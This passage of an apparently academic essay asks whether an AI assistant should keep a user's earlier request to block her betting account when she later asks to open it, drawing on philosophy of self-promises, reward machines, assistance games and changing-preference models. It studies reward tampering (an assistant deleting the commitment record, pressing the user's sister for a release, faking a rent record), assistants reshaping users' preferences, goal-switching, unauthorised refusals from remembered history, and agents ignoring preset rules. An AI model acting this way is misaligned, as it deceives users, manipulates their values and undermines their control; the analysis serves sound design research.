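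Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to those of the present self. He uses this to explain why Fernando, who expects to become less generous, should irrevocably pledge part of his pension to charity. If Ana followed this suggestion on Monday, she would arrive at something like the first row of the table and set the block. On Friday she would arrive at something like the second row and lift it. Pettigrew accepts that people whose preferences reverse in this way are open to exploitation, but he denies that they are irrational. The formula doesn't determine which day's weights an assistant serving Ana should use.

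Pettigrew thinks past values should sometimes count. His example is Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise and to study, so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed suddenly, and she now wants to study physics. Because she benefits from her earlier selves' sacrifices, Pettigrew concludes that she has an obligation to give their preferences some weight. The obligation holds only if the benefit is just, and it is stronger when the sacrifice was greater.

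However, he adds a restriction to prevent "moral blackmail", in which someone does favours to put others in his debt. An act counts as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any if her intentions came true. By this standard, a grandmother makes a sacrifice if she educates her granddaughter so that the girl can choose for herself, but not if she does it so that the girl will go to university.

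This restriction works against commitments, because it favors earlier selves who left a choice open, and a commitment is an attempt to close one. Suppose Ana skipped lunch all week to make up the rent. If she did it so that her later self would pay the landlord, the success of her plan would be her compensation, and Friday's self would owe her nothing under this principle. Her earlier self would have a claim only if she had left Friday's self free to spend the money as she liked. Pettigrew would still permit Ana to give her earlier self weight, but he would not require it.

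An AI system that maximised such an average would also have a reason to change the values it was averaging. The philosopher Simon Goldstein found this problem when he applied Pettigrew's theory to an AI system's own goals. In his example, a system can either make 1,000 paperclips, each worth one point to both its present and its future self, or make 500 paperclips, switch its goal to staples worth ten points each, and make 500 of those. The second plan is worth 500 points to the present self and 5,000 to the future self. With equal weights, its average is 2,750, compared with 1,000 for the first plan, so the system switches. Similarly, an assistant averaging over Ana's selves could raise its average by making her passionately fond of whatever is easiest to provide. One of Goldstein's remedies is to reduce the weight of goals that have become too rewarding, which develops Pettigrew's idea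 of favouring values close to the present ones.

### Promises to oneself

Monday's request may have a claim for a different reason, if it resembles a promise that Ana made to herself. An old objection is that such promises can't bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* trace one version to Rousseau, who cited a legal maxim that nobody is bound by commitments to himself. In 1959 Marcus Singer turned the objection into an argument with three premises, which Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, examines:

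1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release herself from an obligation.

If A and B are both Ana, the first two premises imply that she can release herself, but under the third she can't. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself.

Some critics reply that the person owed a duty can't always cancel it. Daniel Kading gives the example of a promise to do something after the promisee dies. She can no longer release the promisor, but the obligation remains. Muñoz objects that ordinary duties to oneself aren't owed to the dead. The case of Parfit's nobleman is closer to Kading's example, if his younger self really has ceased to exist.

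Paul Schofield argues instead that people have duties to their future selves, and that they can't release themselves from these duties now because they can't yet take up the future self's perspective. Muñoz thinks this forbids too much. It would mean that a patient couldn't agree to have her wisdom teeth out, since she can't yet consent from the perspective of the groggy person in the chair. In Ana's case, Schofield's theory would protect Saturday's self, who has to face the landlord, from Friday's. That gives Ana a reason not to gamble the rent away, but the reason would be just as strong if she had asked for nothing on Monday.

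Muñoz rejects the third premise and quotes Connie Rosati in support. When someone makes a promise to another person, the promisee can cancel it at any time, but the promisor is bound until then. Rosati says the same of promises to oneself. Muñoz compares this with a sovereign who can repeal any law. Hobbes thought such a ruler was already free of the law, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that it binds him until he repeals it.

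So Ana can coherently owe it to herself not to bet on Friday, until she cancels the promise. But Muñoz admits that a duty she can waive so easily may give her no reason to comply. He holds that a reason against doing something must keep its force even if she does it. If Ana consents to betting by deciding to bet, the duty disappears whenever it would constrain her.

He finds the same pattern in promises to accommodating people. Suppose a man has promised a friend a lift from the airport but knows she would gladly let him off. He has a reason not to leave her waiting without first asking to be released, but the promise itself gives him no reason to drive there. Likewise, if Ana promises an assistant on Monday that she won't bet, and knows it will release her whenever she asks, her promise gives her no reason to refrain. For the promise to have any force, the assistant must require something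 more than her decision to bet before it releases her.

Whether Ana can release herself from an earlier promise may depend on the state she is in. *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) argues that people can release themselves only if they do so autonomously. On this view, Ana couldn't cancel Monday's promise while very drunk. It is less clear whether she could when tempted. If temptation has cut the connection between her values and her actions, as Pettigrew thinks, her release looks defective. If she has weighed the pleasure against the risk and chosen the pleasure, it looks like an ordinary decision. Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

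Another possibility, which Kading pointed out, is for the promisee to transfer the power of release to a third party or promise not to use it. Ana could say on Monday that only her sister may lift the block before Saturday. The promise would then stay in force even if Ana decided to bet. If the landlord had already collected the rent, she could ring her sister and explain.

### What the assistant would need to know

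Each position makes the answer depend on different facts about Ana:

| Position | What the assistant would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Parfit on the nobleman | Whether it gave an undertaking, and how much of the person who received it remains |
| Hedden | What Ana now thinks of Monday's judgement |
| Bratman and Holton | Whether she foresaw this temptation, what the block was for, and whether she will be glad of it |
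| Pettigrew | How much each self values each result, and whose weights to use |
| Rosati and Muñoz | Who can release her, and whether that person has done so |

Much of this is easier to learn on Monday than on Friday. The assistant can't assume that the earlier decision was the clear-headed one. If Ana had just lost a month's wages and was disgusted with herself, Monday's request may have come from a passing mood too. She may have asked under pressure from a partner or while drunk. To compare the two selves fairly, the assistant has to apply the same tests to both, so it needs a record of the circumstances in which she asked.

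The scope of the request matters as much. Ana didn't specify whether she could reverse the block, whether it should continue once the rent is safe, or whether it covers a free bet that can't lose her money. The assistant could settle most of this by asking her on Monday what the block is for. If she answers "to protect the rent", the assistant can open the account once the rent has gone out and still be carrying out her request. If she answers "to stop me betting, whatever I say", the landlord collecting the rent early is no reason to open it.

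Even a complete record may not settle what to do about a real change of values. Suppose Ana said on Monday that the block should hold whatever she later wanted, but by Friday, sober and well informed, she thinks she was being a prude. For Hedden, her Friday judgement determines what she should do now, and by Parfit's reasoning she is still close enough to her Monday self to release the assistant. Holton's case for refusing to reconsider is weak here because it was about temptation, and Ana isn't tempted. Pettigrew's formula could support either keeping or lifting the block. If Ana gave her sister the power of release, the assistant would know whom to ask, but her sister would face the same question.

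## Can an objective be made to depend on a person's history?

Regardless of who has the final say on Friday, Ana's request on Monday can influence the assistant only if the assistant's objective takes it into account. Many models of preference already use the past, but in different ways. A model can treat Ana's past as a cause of what she wants on Friday, since years of betting have given her a taste for it. It can treat her past as evidence of what she wants, as it would her bank statements. Or it can treat her past request as a reason in itself, so that what the assistant should do depends on what she asked for, even if it knows exactly what she wants now. Only a model that uses the past in this third way represents her commitment.

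### A taste built up by past betting

The best-known economic model of the past as a cause is about addiction. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, made a person's utility at each moment depend on a stock of past consumption:

$$u = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)], \qquad \dot{S}(t) = c(t) - \delta S(t) - h[D(t)]$$

Here *c* is consumption of the habit-forming good and *y* is consumption of everything else. The stock *S* grows with *c* and fades at the rate δ. *D* is spending that changes the stock directly, which could include treatment. In this theory, a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now makes her consume more later. Becker and Murphy list gambling, liquor, jogging and religion among the things that are addictive to some people.

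A toy version shows how the model explains Ana's desire to bet on Friday. Suppose each evening of betting adds 1 to her stock, and the stock halves every week. A bet is worth 0.5 plus the current stock, and a quiet evening is worth 1. This leaves out the future costs that Becker and Murphy's consumer also weighs. If Ana has bet every Friday for months, her stock on Friday is 1, so a bet is worth 1.5 and she wants to bet. Someone who has never bet would value a bet at 0.5 and stay in. If Ana missed two Fridays in a row, her stock would fall to 0.25 and she would stay in too.

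But asking for a block isn't betting, so the request doesn't change the stock. Ana therefore has the same stock, and the same preferences, after $h_1$, the history in which she asked, as after $h_0$, in which she didn't. The model also doesn't explain why she asked. Becker and Murphy's consumer has stable preferences and follows a consistent plan, so if she bets on Friday, she already intended to on Monday, and a block would only stop her from carrying out her plan.

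A preference model might need a memory, such as a stock of past consumption. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) derives the smallest memory sufficient for any given history-dependent preferences. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if each possible future plan is equally good after either one, and if they stay equivalent after any common next step. If Ana's preferences depend only on her stock, the method merges $h_1$ and $h_0$. If her preferences also make breaking a request worse than never having made one, the method keeps the histories separate. Whether the request belongs in the memory therefore depends on whether the preferences already give it weight. Haskell also assumes that the decision-maker always agrees with her future self once she learns what state she is in. That assumption rules out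 Ana's conflict, though it could still hold for an assistant's objective.

### The past as a clue

Assistants with long-term memory can use the past as evidence. *HabitusMem* (2026) trains a language model to turn past exchanges into beliefs about a user's "preference state", which covers her lasting dispositions, present circumstances and explicit constraints. New observations reinforce or revise these beliefs. Such a memory could store Monday's request as an explicit constraint, with a note of its scope and whether it still applies. But the memory is meant to work out what Ana wants now, and on Friday night she says so directly.

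If the assistant could read Ana's mind on Friday, it would need no more evidence about her wishes. But that would not settle whether anyone had released it from Monday's request.

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat evidence as a claim. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that let what they have learned about a user override her current instruction without her permission. Yang distinguishes this from keeping a rule that the user meant to last. In one public report, a programmer who wanted to learn how the parts of a project fitted together told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

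To study the unauthorised kind, Yang had six models advise a simulated executive who had removed an employee. After ten rounds of conversation, the executive asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the position the executive and the model had built up. Without the conversation, the five models tested wrote all 130 documents requested. After the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4 out of 45, while GPT-5.5 wrote all 45. Yet when the executive asked for an opinion, nearly all of each model's responses gave a view based on the earlier conversation. The models had similar evidence about the user but differed in how much authority they gave it.

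The executive never asked to be held to anything, so all these histories resemble $h_0$ in Ana's test. The results show that some models withhold help when nobody has authorised them to, but not how firmly they would keep a promise.

Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people, using scripted replies instead of a live model. Some participants asked for a letter cancelling an investment and received one that only suspended it. Of these, 75% sent the letter, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. An assistant that keeps Ana's account shut should therefore tell her so and explain why, instead of appearing to do what she asked.

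### Rewards for whole histories

A designer can make the past count by letting the reward depend on the whole history. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove worked out how to do this without storing everything that has happened. In their example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, so two deliveries that look identical can earn different rewards. They note that commands, unlike constant goals, can expire or be fulfilled, forgotten or pre-empted.

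They state such rewards in a logic whose formulas are about the past. One of its operators is "since", and it is enough to express Monday's request:

$$\text{open} \wedge (\neg\text{release}\ \text{ since }\ \text{request})$$

The formula is true on Friday if the assistant opens the account, Ana has asked for a block, and nobody has released the assistant since. The designer assigns a penalty to any moment when the formula is true.

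Bacchus and colleagues then convert the problem into an ordinary one by adding to each state a label that keeps only the relevant part of the past. For Ana, the label needs one yes-or-no entry, which records whether her request stands, and a rule for updating it. The request stands today if she makes it today, or if it stood yesterday and nobody has released the assistant today. The stored entry matters here because breaking the request carries a penalty. Storing a request made no difference under empowerment, because a neutral score does not depend on what the entry means.

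### What rewards on present states can't express

Without the label, no choice of rewards would work. As with empowerment, an action gets the same score after any two histories that end in the same state, so it can't be better to keep the account shut after $h_1$ but better to open it after $h_0$.

This is an instance of a general result that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or, as in Ana's case, as a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, there are tasks that no reward on present states can express.

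In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable assignments optimal also makes both actions optimal in both states, so an agent that uses the same action everywhere does equally well. In another example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one, but the state records only its position. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They leave rewards on histories to future work, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that they give counterexamples but not a full account of which tasks are inexpressible.

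The result is relative to what the state records. It shows that the assistant needs some memory of Monday, and the label provides it.

Some objectives need memory even if nobody has requested anything. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves for each day it is delayed. A day of work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by a tenth for each day of delay. Playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working and 1.00 for always playing, so the agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it always plays, which is the worst of the three plans.

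The agent would keep to its plan if it went on using the first day's values. By those values, playing on the second day is worth 0.25 and working is worth 0.27, so the agent would work. Pitis proves that, under some plausible axioms, combining objectives with different discount rates requires rewards that depend on the past. Pitis also offers a remedy that adds one parameter per objective to the state.

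With this memory, Ana's assistant would stick to whatever plan looked best when it started counting. If it started on Monday, it might well keep the account shut on Friday, but it would do so whether or not Ana had asked it to. An objective can therefore depend on history without representing a commitment.

### An automaton for Monday's request

A reward machine makes the dependence on a request explicit. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states. A labelling function determines which events have just occurred, and a transition function uses them to give the next state. The automaton's current state determines how the agent earns reward. The reward may depend on what happened earlier in the world, but the automaton's state records the relevant part of that history. Standard learning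 methods therefore work as usual when the present state of the world and the state of the automaton are treated as a single state.

Ana's automaton needs four states: *none*, *active*, *released* and *broken*. Suppose that opening the account is worth 1, the same as the one bit of empowerment it gave her earlier, and that breaking an active request carries a penalty of 3.

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
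|---|---|---|---|
| none | Ana asks for a block | active | 0 |
| none | The assistant opens the account | none | 1 |
| active | Someone entitled to cancel the request does so | released | 0 |
| active | Saturday morning arrives | none | 0 |
| active | The assistant opens the account | broken | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| released | The assistant opens the account | released | 1 |
| released | Ana asks for a block again | active | 0 |
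| broken | Saturday morning arrives | none | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing, and so does keeping the account shut.

In the variant where Ana is tempted and nobody has cancelled the request, the automaton is in *active* on Friday night after $h_1$. Opening the account earns −2 and keeping it shut earns 0, so the assistant keeps it shut. After $h_0$ the automaton is in *none*, and the assistant opens the account to earn 1. The best actions differ in the way Ana asked for, so this objective passes the test that empowerment failed. This requires a penalty greater than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, opening the account would earn 0.5 after $h_1$, so the assistant would open it after both histories.

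The assistant also avoids the reversal in Heitzig and Potham's model. These rewards don't depend on its later plans, so it ranks Friday's actions the same way on Monday as on Friday.

Automata of this kind can't count indefinitely. "No more than three bets a month" needs only a few extra states, but "never more bets in total than payments into my savings" could need any number of states. Classical reward machines are also limited to fixed rewards, a restriction that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) sets out to remove.

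### Who can release, when a request lapses and what counts as breach

The automaton works for Ana only if its transitions suit her, and somebody has to choose them. The entry about cancelling a request leaves open who is entitled to do it. Different answers lead to different results on Friday, although the rewards are the same throughout:

| What counts as a release | Ana is tempted | The landlord has collected the rent |
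|---|---|---|
| Any request from Ana for access | Opens | Opens |
| A bank record showing that the rent has gone out | Stays shut | Opens |
| A message from her sister | Stays shut unless her sister agrees | Opens if her sister agrees |
| Nothing before Saturday | Stays shut | Stays shut |

The automaton fails the test under the rule in the top row because Ana's request for access cancels the block. This is the old puzzle about releasing oneself from a promise, and the formalism doesn't solve it.

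Computer scientists have developed more detailed versions for transactions between software agents. In *Committment-Based Data-Aware Multi-Agent-Contexts Systems* (2014), every commitment has a debtor, who must bring something about, and a creditor, to whom it is owed. The parties can fulfill, cancel or release a commitment, or delegate or assign it to someone else. *Tosca* (2017) gives the example of a merchant who quotes a price. If the customer doesn't pay within ten units of time, the merchant's commitment to ship the goods expires. If the customer pays and the merchant doesn't ship within five more units, the merchant has violated the commitment.

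Recent designs for AI agents keep these distinctions. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has nine statuses, and a change of status depends on who acted, which version of the agreement applies and the evidence. An assistant that recorded these details could tell a release by Ana's sister from an unsupported claim by Ana. But these systems assume that the parties are distinct and that everyone knows who the creditor is. On Friday, Ana is both the creditor and the person asking to break the commitment, and no list of statuses determines whether she can still speak for the creditor she was on Monday.

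The rule for lapsing is also a choice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could tell an assistant to do something automatically, ask first or never do it. "Never" applied only for the rest of the session, so a rule like that would not help Ana if Friday's conversation counted as a new session.

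The definition of breach determines how far the assistant will go to enforce Ana's request. In the table above, the assistant breaches the request only by opening the account, so a bet Ana places on another site doesn't count. If any bet by Ana counted as a breach, the assistant would have a reason to watch her other accounts and block them, which she never requested. A narrower definition might let it open the account just long enough for her to withdraw her winnings.

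### Power within the limits she has set

A present-capacity objective could also be combined with an automaton. Let *u* be the automaton's state and *W* a measure of Ana's power after the assistant takes action *a* in state *s* of the world. The assistant then solves

$$\max_{a \in A(s,u)} W(s,a)$$

where $A(s,u)$ contains only the actions that break no active commitment. When Ana hasn't asked for anything, the assistant simply gives her as much power as it can. Once she has, it does so within the limits she set. It would also respect a request made on principle, such as never to order meat.

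A constraint has an advantage over a penalty because no gain in power can outweigh it. Suppose the assistant counts Ana's possible evenings in bits and subtracts 3 bits for breaking the request. With the account shut, she has two possible evenings, or 1 bit. If the site offers 15 distinguishable bets, opening the account gives her 17 possible evenings, or about 4.1 bits. The site offers enough bets that the gain of 3.1 bits exceeds the penalty, so the assistant opens the account.

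The closest published framework is Heitzig and Potham's, but their assistant makes commitments when doing so raises its score. In the hybrid, a valid request from Ana creates the commitment regardless of its effect on the score. This rule must be fixed because a block lowers Ana's power on Friday, and an assistant free to choose might decline it or talk her out of it.

One drawback of the hybrid is that it can keep enforcing commitments after their purpose has passed. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to refuse all takeaway orders while she saves for a deposit on a flat. If she buys the flat and forgets her request, the block stays in force until someone notices. With ten commitments of this kind, each in one of four states, a planner may have to consider 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Commitments can also conflict. If Ana has told the assistant never to touch her savings and never to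 miss a rent payment, in some months it may have no permitted action, and the formula gives no answer.

Giving every request the same expiry date would clear out old ones, but it would also end requests made on principle. The assistant could instead ask Ana to review her commitments every few months, preferably when she isn't tempted to break any.

Another problem is that some requests never reach the record. Suppose that on Monday Ana had only said, "I really shouldn't bet this Friday." The labelling function might miss this, or register a commitment she never meant to make. With a penalty of 3 and a gain of 1, keeping the account shut is better if there is more than a one in three chance that she meant it as a request. A strict constraint has no such threshold unless the designer adds one. If any possible request counted, the assistant would soon enforce rules that Ana never made, which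 is the kind of override Yang describes. The assistant would do better to ask her on Monday whether she wants a block.

Even a recorded request may not be enough, because writing a commitment into the formal objective doesn't guarantee that a trained system will follow it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported failures, finds that control tends to shift towards constraints set in advance as agents work with less supervision. It also includes cases in which agents ignored rules set before they ran.

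### What the assistant gains from a release

The hybrid also gives the assistant a reason to remove the constraint. Ana has 1 bit on Friday while the request is active, but if it is cancelled, the assistant can open the account and give her 2 bits. Unless something prevents this, an assistant that plans ahead will value the cancellation at 1 bit, however it comes about.

This is a form of what AI researchers call reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. It can change the settings that determine what each is worth, so it scores highest by making both valuable and collecting both. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), distinguishes three ways to tamper, all of which Ana's assistant might use. It could rewrite the reward function, for example by deleting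 Monday's entry. It could influence the people who provide feedback, by persuading Ana's sister that one bet won't hurt. Or it could manipulate the inputs, by presenting a false record that the rent has gone out.

Deleting entries and falsifying records are the easier problems, because a designer can keep the record and the bank's data where the assistant can't alter them. But the assistant has to be able to talk to Ana and her sister, so it could still press them for a release. The designer could remove the motive by making a release worth nothing to the assistant, but then it would have no reason to open the account after a genuine release. Another option is to ignore any release that the assistant prompted. The assistant would then gain nothing by nagging Ana's sister, but also nothing by asking Ana whether the landlord had already collected the rent.

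## What do assistance games do when preferences change?

A designer could have the assistant learn what Ana wants instead of making it an automaton that follows written rules. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together to serve the person's preferences, which the machine isn't given at the start. The machine has no goals of its own, so it has a reason to learn those preferences by watching, listening and asking. Monday's request and Friday's message are both evidence of what Ana wants, and the assistant's choice on Friday depends on how it combines them.

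### One preference behind every message

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the standard assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both their actions, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. θ is drawn once, at the start of the game, and never changes.

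The robot learns from what the human does, so she can gain by acting in a way that teaches it her preferences. In one example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples. If the robot started out treating all preferences as equally likely and assumed she was acting as she would alone, it would conclude from the two staples that she strongly favours them and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

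Monday's request could be a lesson of this kind. But if θ never changes and Ana always acts on it, she has no reason to commit herself in advance. If she is better off not betting, she won't ask for access on Friday. An assistant that hears both requests therefore has to treat at least one as a mistake.

The most common way to allow for mistakes is a model called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise. The probability that a person makes choice *c* rises with its expected utility:

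$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

If β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice.

Suppose that θ has two possible values, "better shut" and "better open", that the assistant starts with 50% on each, and that each of Ana's messages expresses θ correctly 90% of the time. After she asks for a block on Monday and for access on Friday, the probability of "better shut" is

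$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

The two messages cancel out, and they would do so in either order.

A designer could assume that Ana is less reliable on Friday nights, say 70%. The probability of "better shut" then rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, and the assistant keeps the account shut if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without Monday's request, Friday's message alone would leave the probability at 30%, and the assistant would open the account. Monday's request changes the best action in the way she asked for, so the game passes the test.

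It passes only if she doesn't keep asking. If she sends the same message three times on Friday, the probability of "better shut" falls to about 41% and the assistant opens the account. The model treats each message as a separate chance to slip, like pressing the wrong button. But her temptation lasts all evening, so the third message adds almost no evidence to the first. Random noise can't represent a lasting temptation, so the assistant can't tell a broken resolution from a typing error.

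Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Monday's request therefore matters only as evidence about θ, and it stops mattering once the assistant is certain of θ.

A fixed θ handles new information well. It describes how Ana evaluates every possible situation, so it can include "no betting while the rent is in the account". When the landlord collects the rent, the best action changes although θ stays the same.

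### Reading a detour

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled some of the noise as temptation. They assumed that people discount a reward *d* steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*), which is called hyperbolic discounting. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, that person would switch and take the $100.

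Their model includes two kinds of people who discount this way. Naive people expect their later selves to keep to the present plan, while sophisticated people correctly predict that they will switch. On a small simulated map, both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The naive walker takes the shortest route and ends up in the doughnut shop, while the sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid it.

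The detour is a precommitment, and it is evidence of the walker's preferences. It makes most sense if she wants to go to the café and expects to be tempted on the way. If she cared little for the café, she would have gone straight to the nearest doughnuts, and if she cared about the café enormously, she could have walked past the shop safely.

Monday's request tells the assistant the same two things about Ana. Suppose she could be any of three kinds of person, each equally likely beforehand, with these illustrative probabilities:

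| What Ana is like | Asks for a block on Monday | Asks for access on Friday | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers not to bet, but tempted on Fridays | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Prefers to bet | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Prefers not to bet, and not tempted | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

After both messages, the probability that she prefers not to bet is 0.405/0.423, or about 96%, so the assistant keeps the account shut. If she had made no request on Monday, the probability would be about 34%, and the assistant would open the account. Repeating Friday's message now would make little difference, because a tempted person would repeat it too.

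This is the best result that any model of Ana's preferences has given so far. It depends on the assistant interpreting people's behaviour correctly, and the evidence on that is mixed. Evans and colleagues asked volunteers to explain the walkers' behaviour. The 120 volunteers who were told that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. Others, who knew nothing about the walker, more often suggested a mistaken belief, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, or a different taste in doughnuts.

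In a third experiment, 50 volunteers saw a simulated walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. Of the volunteers, 54% thought so, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. The comparison also shows only how people interpret such behaviour, because nobody could check what the walker "really" wanted.

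Watching for longer may not help. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to determine the best policy for them. An assistant would need other evidence, such as what Ana says about herself on a calm afternoon.

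The table above leaves out the possibility that Ana's underlying preferences have changed. In the model of Evans and colleagues, a person's underlying utilities never change, and she reverses her choices only because of discounting. If Ana has spent the week thinking and now sincerely regards Friday betting as a pleasure worth its risk, the assistant will still be 96% confident that she prefers not to bet. Du and colleagues similarly found that their goal-inferring assistant did badly when the true goal was missing from its list.

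### When the assistant can change what a person wants

Adding "her values have changed" to the list creates a new difficulty, because the assistant may have changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with a case very like Ana's. A user with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, then learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

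Their model is a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has a set of world states *S*, a set Θ of states of mind, a set of actions *A*, a reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind θ, and a rule for what happens next:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In this model, θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her beliefs and moods. The assistant's action $a_t$ helps determine both the next θ and the next state of the world. Each $R_\theta$ can also score events that happen while she is in a different state of mind, so Ana's preferences on Monday can be used to evaluate what happens on Friday night.

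Often no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person might reach, so the designer has to choose which of the person's evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues call such problems normatively ambiguous, and they compare eight choices using simple examples.

In the first example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but as a believer he would score them at 100 and −100. The second example adapts Parfit's case of wanting above all to be a poet. Derek has that ambition, but he would hate the life if his assistant pushed him into it. In the third, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised she favours nudges, even for times when she is tired.

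The table gives the best policy under each objective, if Bob starts as a non-believer and Diana starts tired.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed | Left alone |
| Real-time | At each step, the person as she is then | Exposed | Left alone | Nudged |
| Final | The person at the end | Exposed | Pushed until the last step | Nudged |
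| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the assistant | Left alone | Pushed | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic | The person now, about the next step only | Left alone | Pushed | Left alone |
| Privileged | One self whom the designer selects | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
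| ParetoUD | Every possible self, none of whom may end up worse off than without the assistant | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |

The real-time objective can reward an assistant for changing people's preferences, though it may seem the most natural objective because it requires only that people be satisfied at each moment. For Bob, the first exposure loses 100 points and every later one gains 100, so over three steps exposing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting where the assistant can change a person's preferences once, irreversibly. The assistant will do so if the change raises her average satisfaction and it plans far enough ahead.

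Shortening the planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A news recommender that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait because clickbait gets an immediate reaction. Planning further ahead lets it account for the trust it would lose. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The initial objective looks safer, because the assistant gains nothing by making later selves easier to please. But the assistant still pushes Derek into a career he would hate, because his starting self wants it. The objective can also lock people into their starting preferences. If Bob had begun as a believer, the assistant would have kept exposing him, and if he had stopped believing, it would have converted him back.

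The cautious objectives have a different fault. Under the constrained real-time objective and under ParetoUD, the assistant in these three examples does nothing at all, so Diana stays on the couch. (The name ParetoUD combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", the requirement that no self loses.)

Bob's and Diana's columns also match under every objective with a definite answer, because Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples the same mathematics and changed only the story. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to convert Bob. If that intuition is right, no formula that uses only the scores and the transitions can give the right answer in both cases.

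Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can restrict an assistant to changes that every self would welcome, in which case it will often do nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk choosing wrongly. Carroll and colleagues add that people manage without a theory to help friends and relatives whose preferences change, and they hope that AI systems can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

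### The initial self and the current self on Friday

To apply the model to Ana, suppose she has two states of mind, calm on Monday and tempted on Friday. When she is calm, she scores a Friday with the account shut at 1 and a Friday with it open at −10. When she is tempted, she scores the shut account at −1 and the open one at 5.

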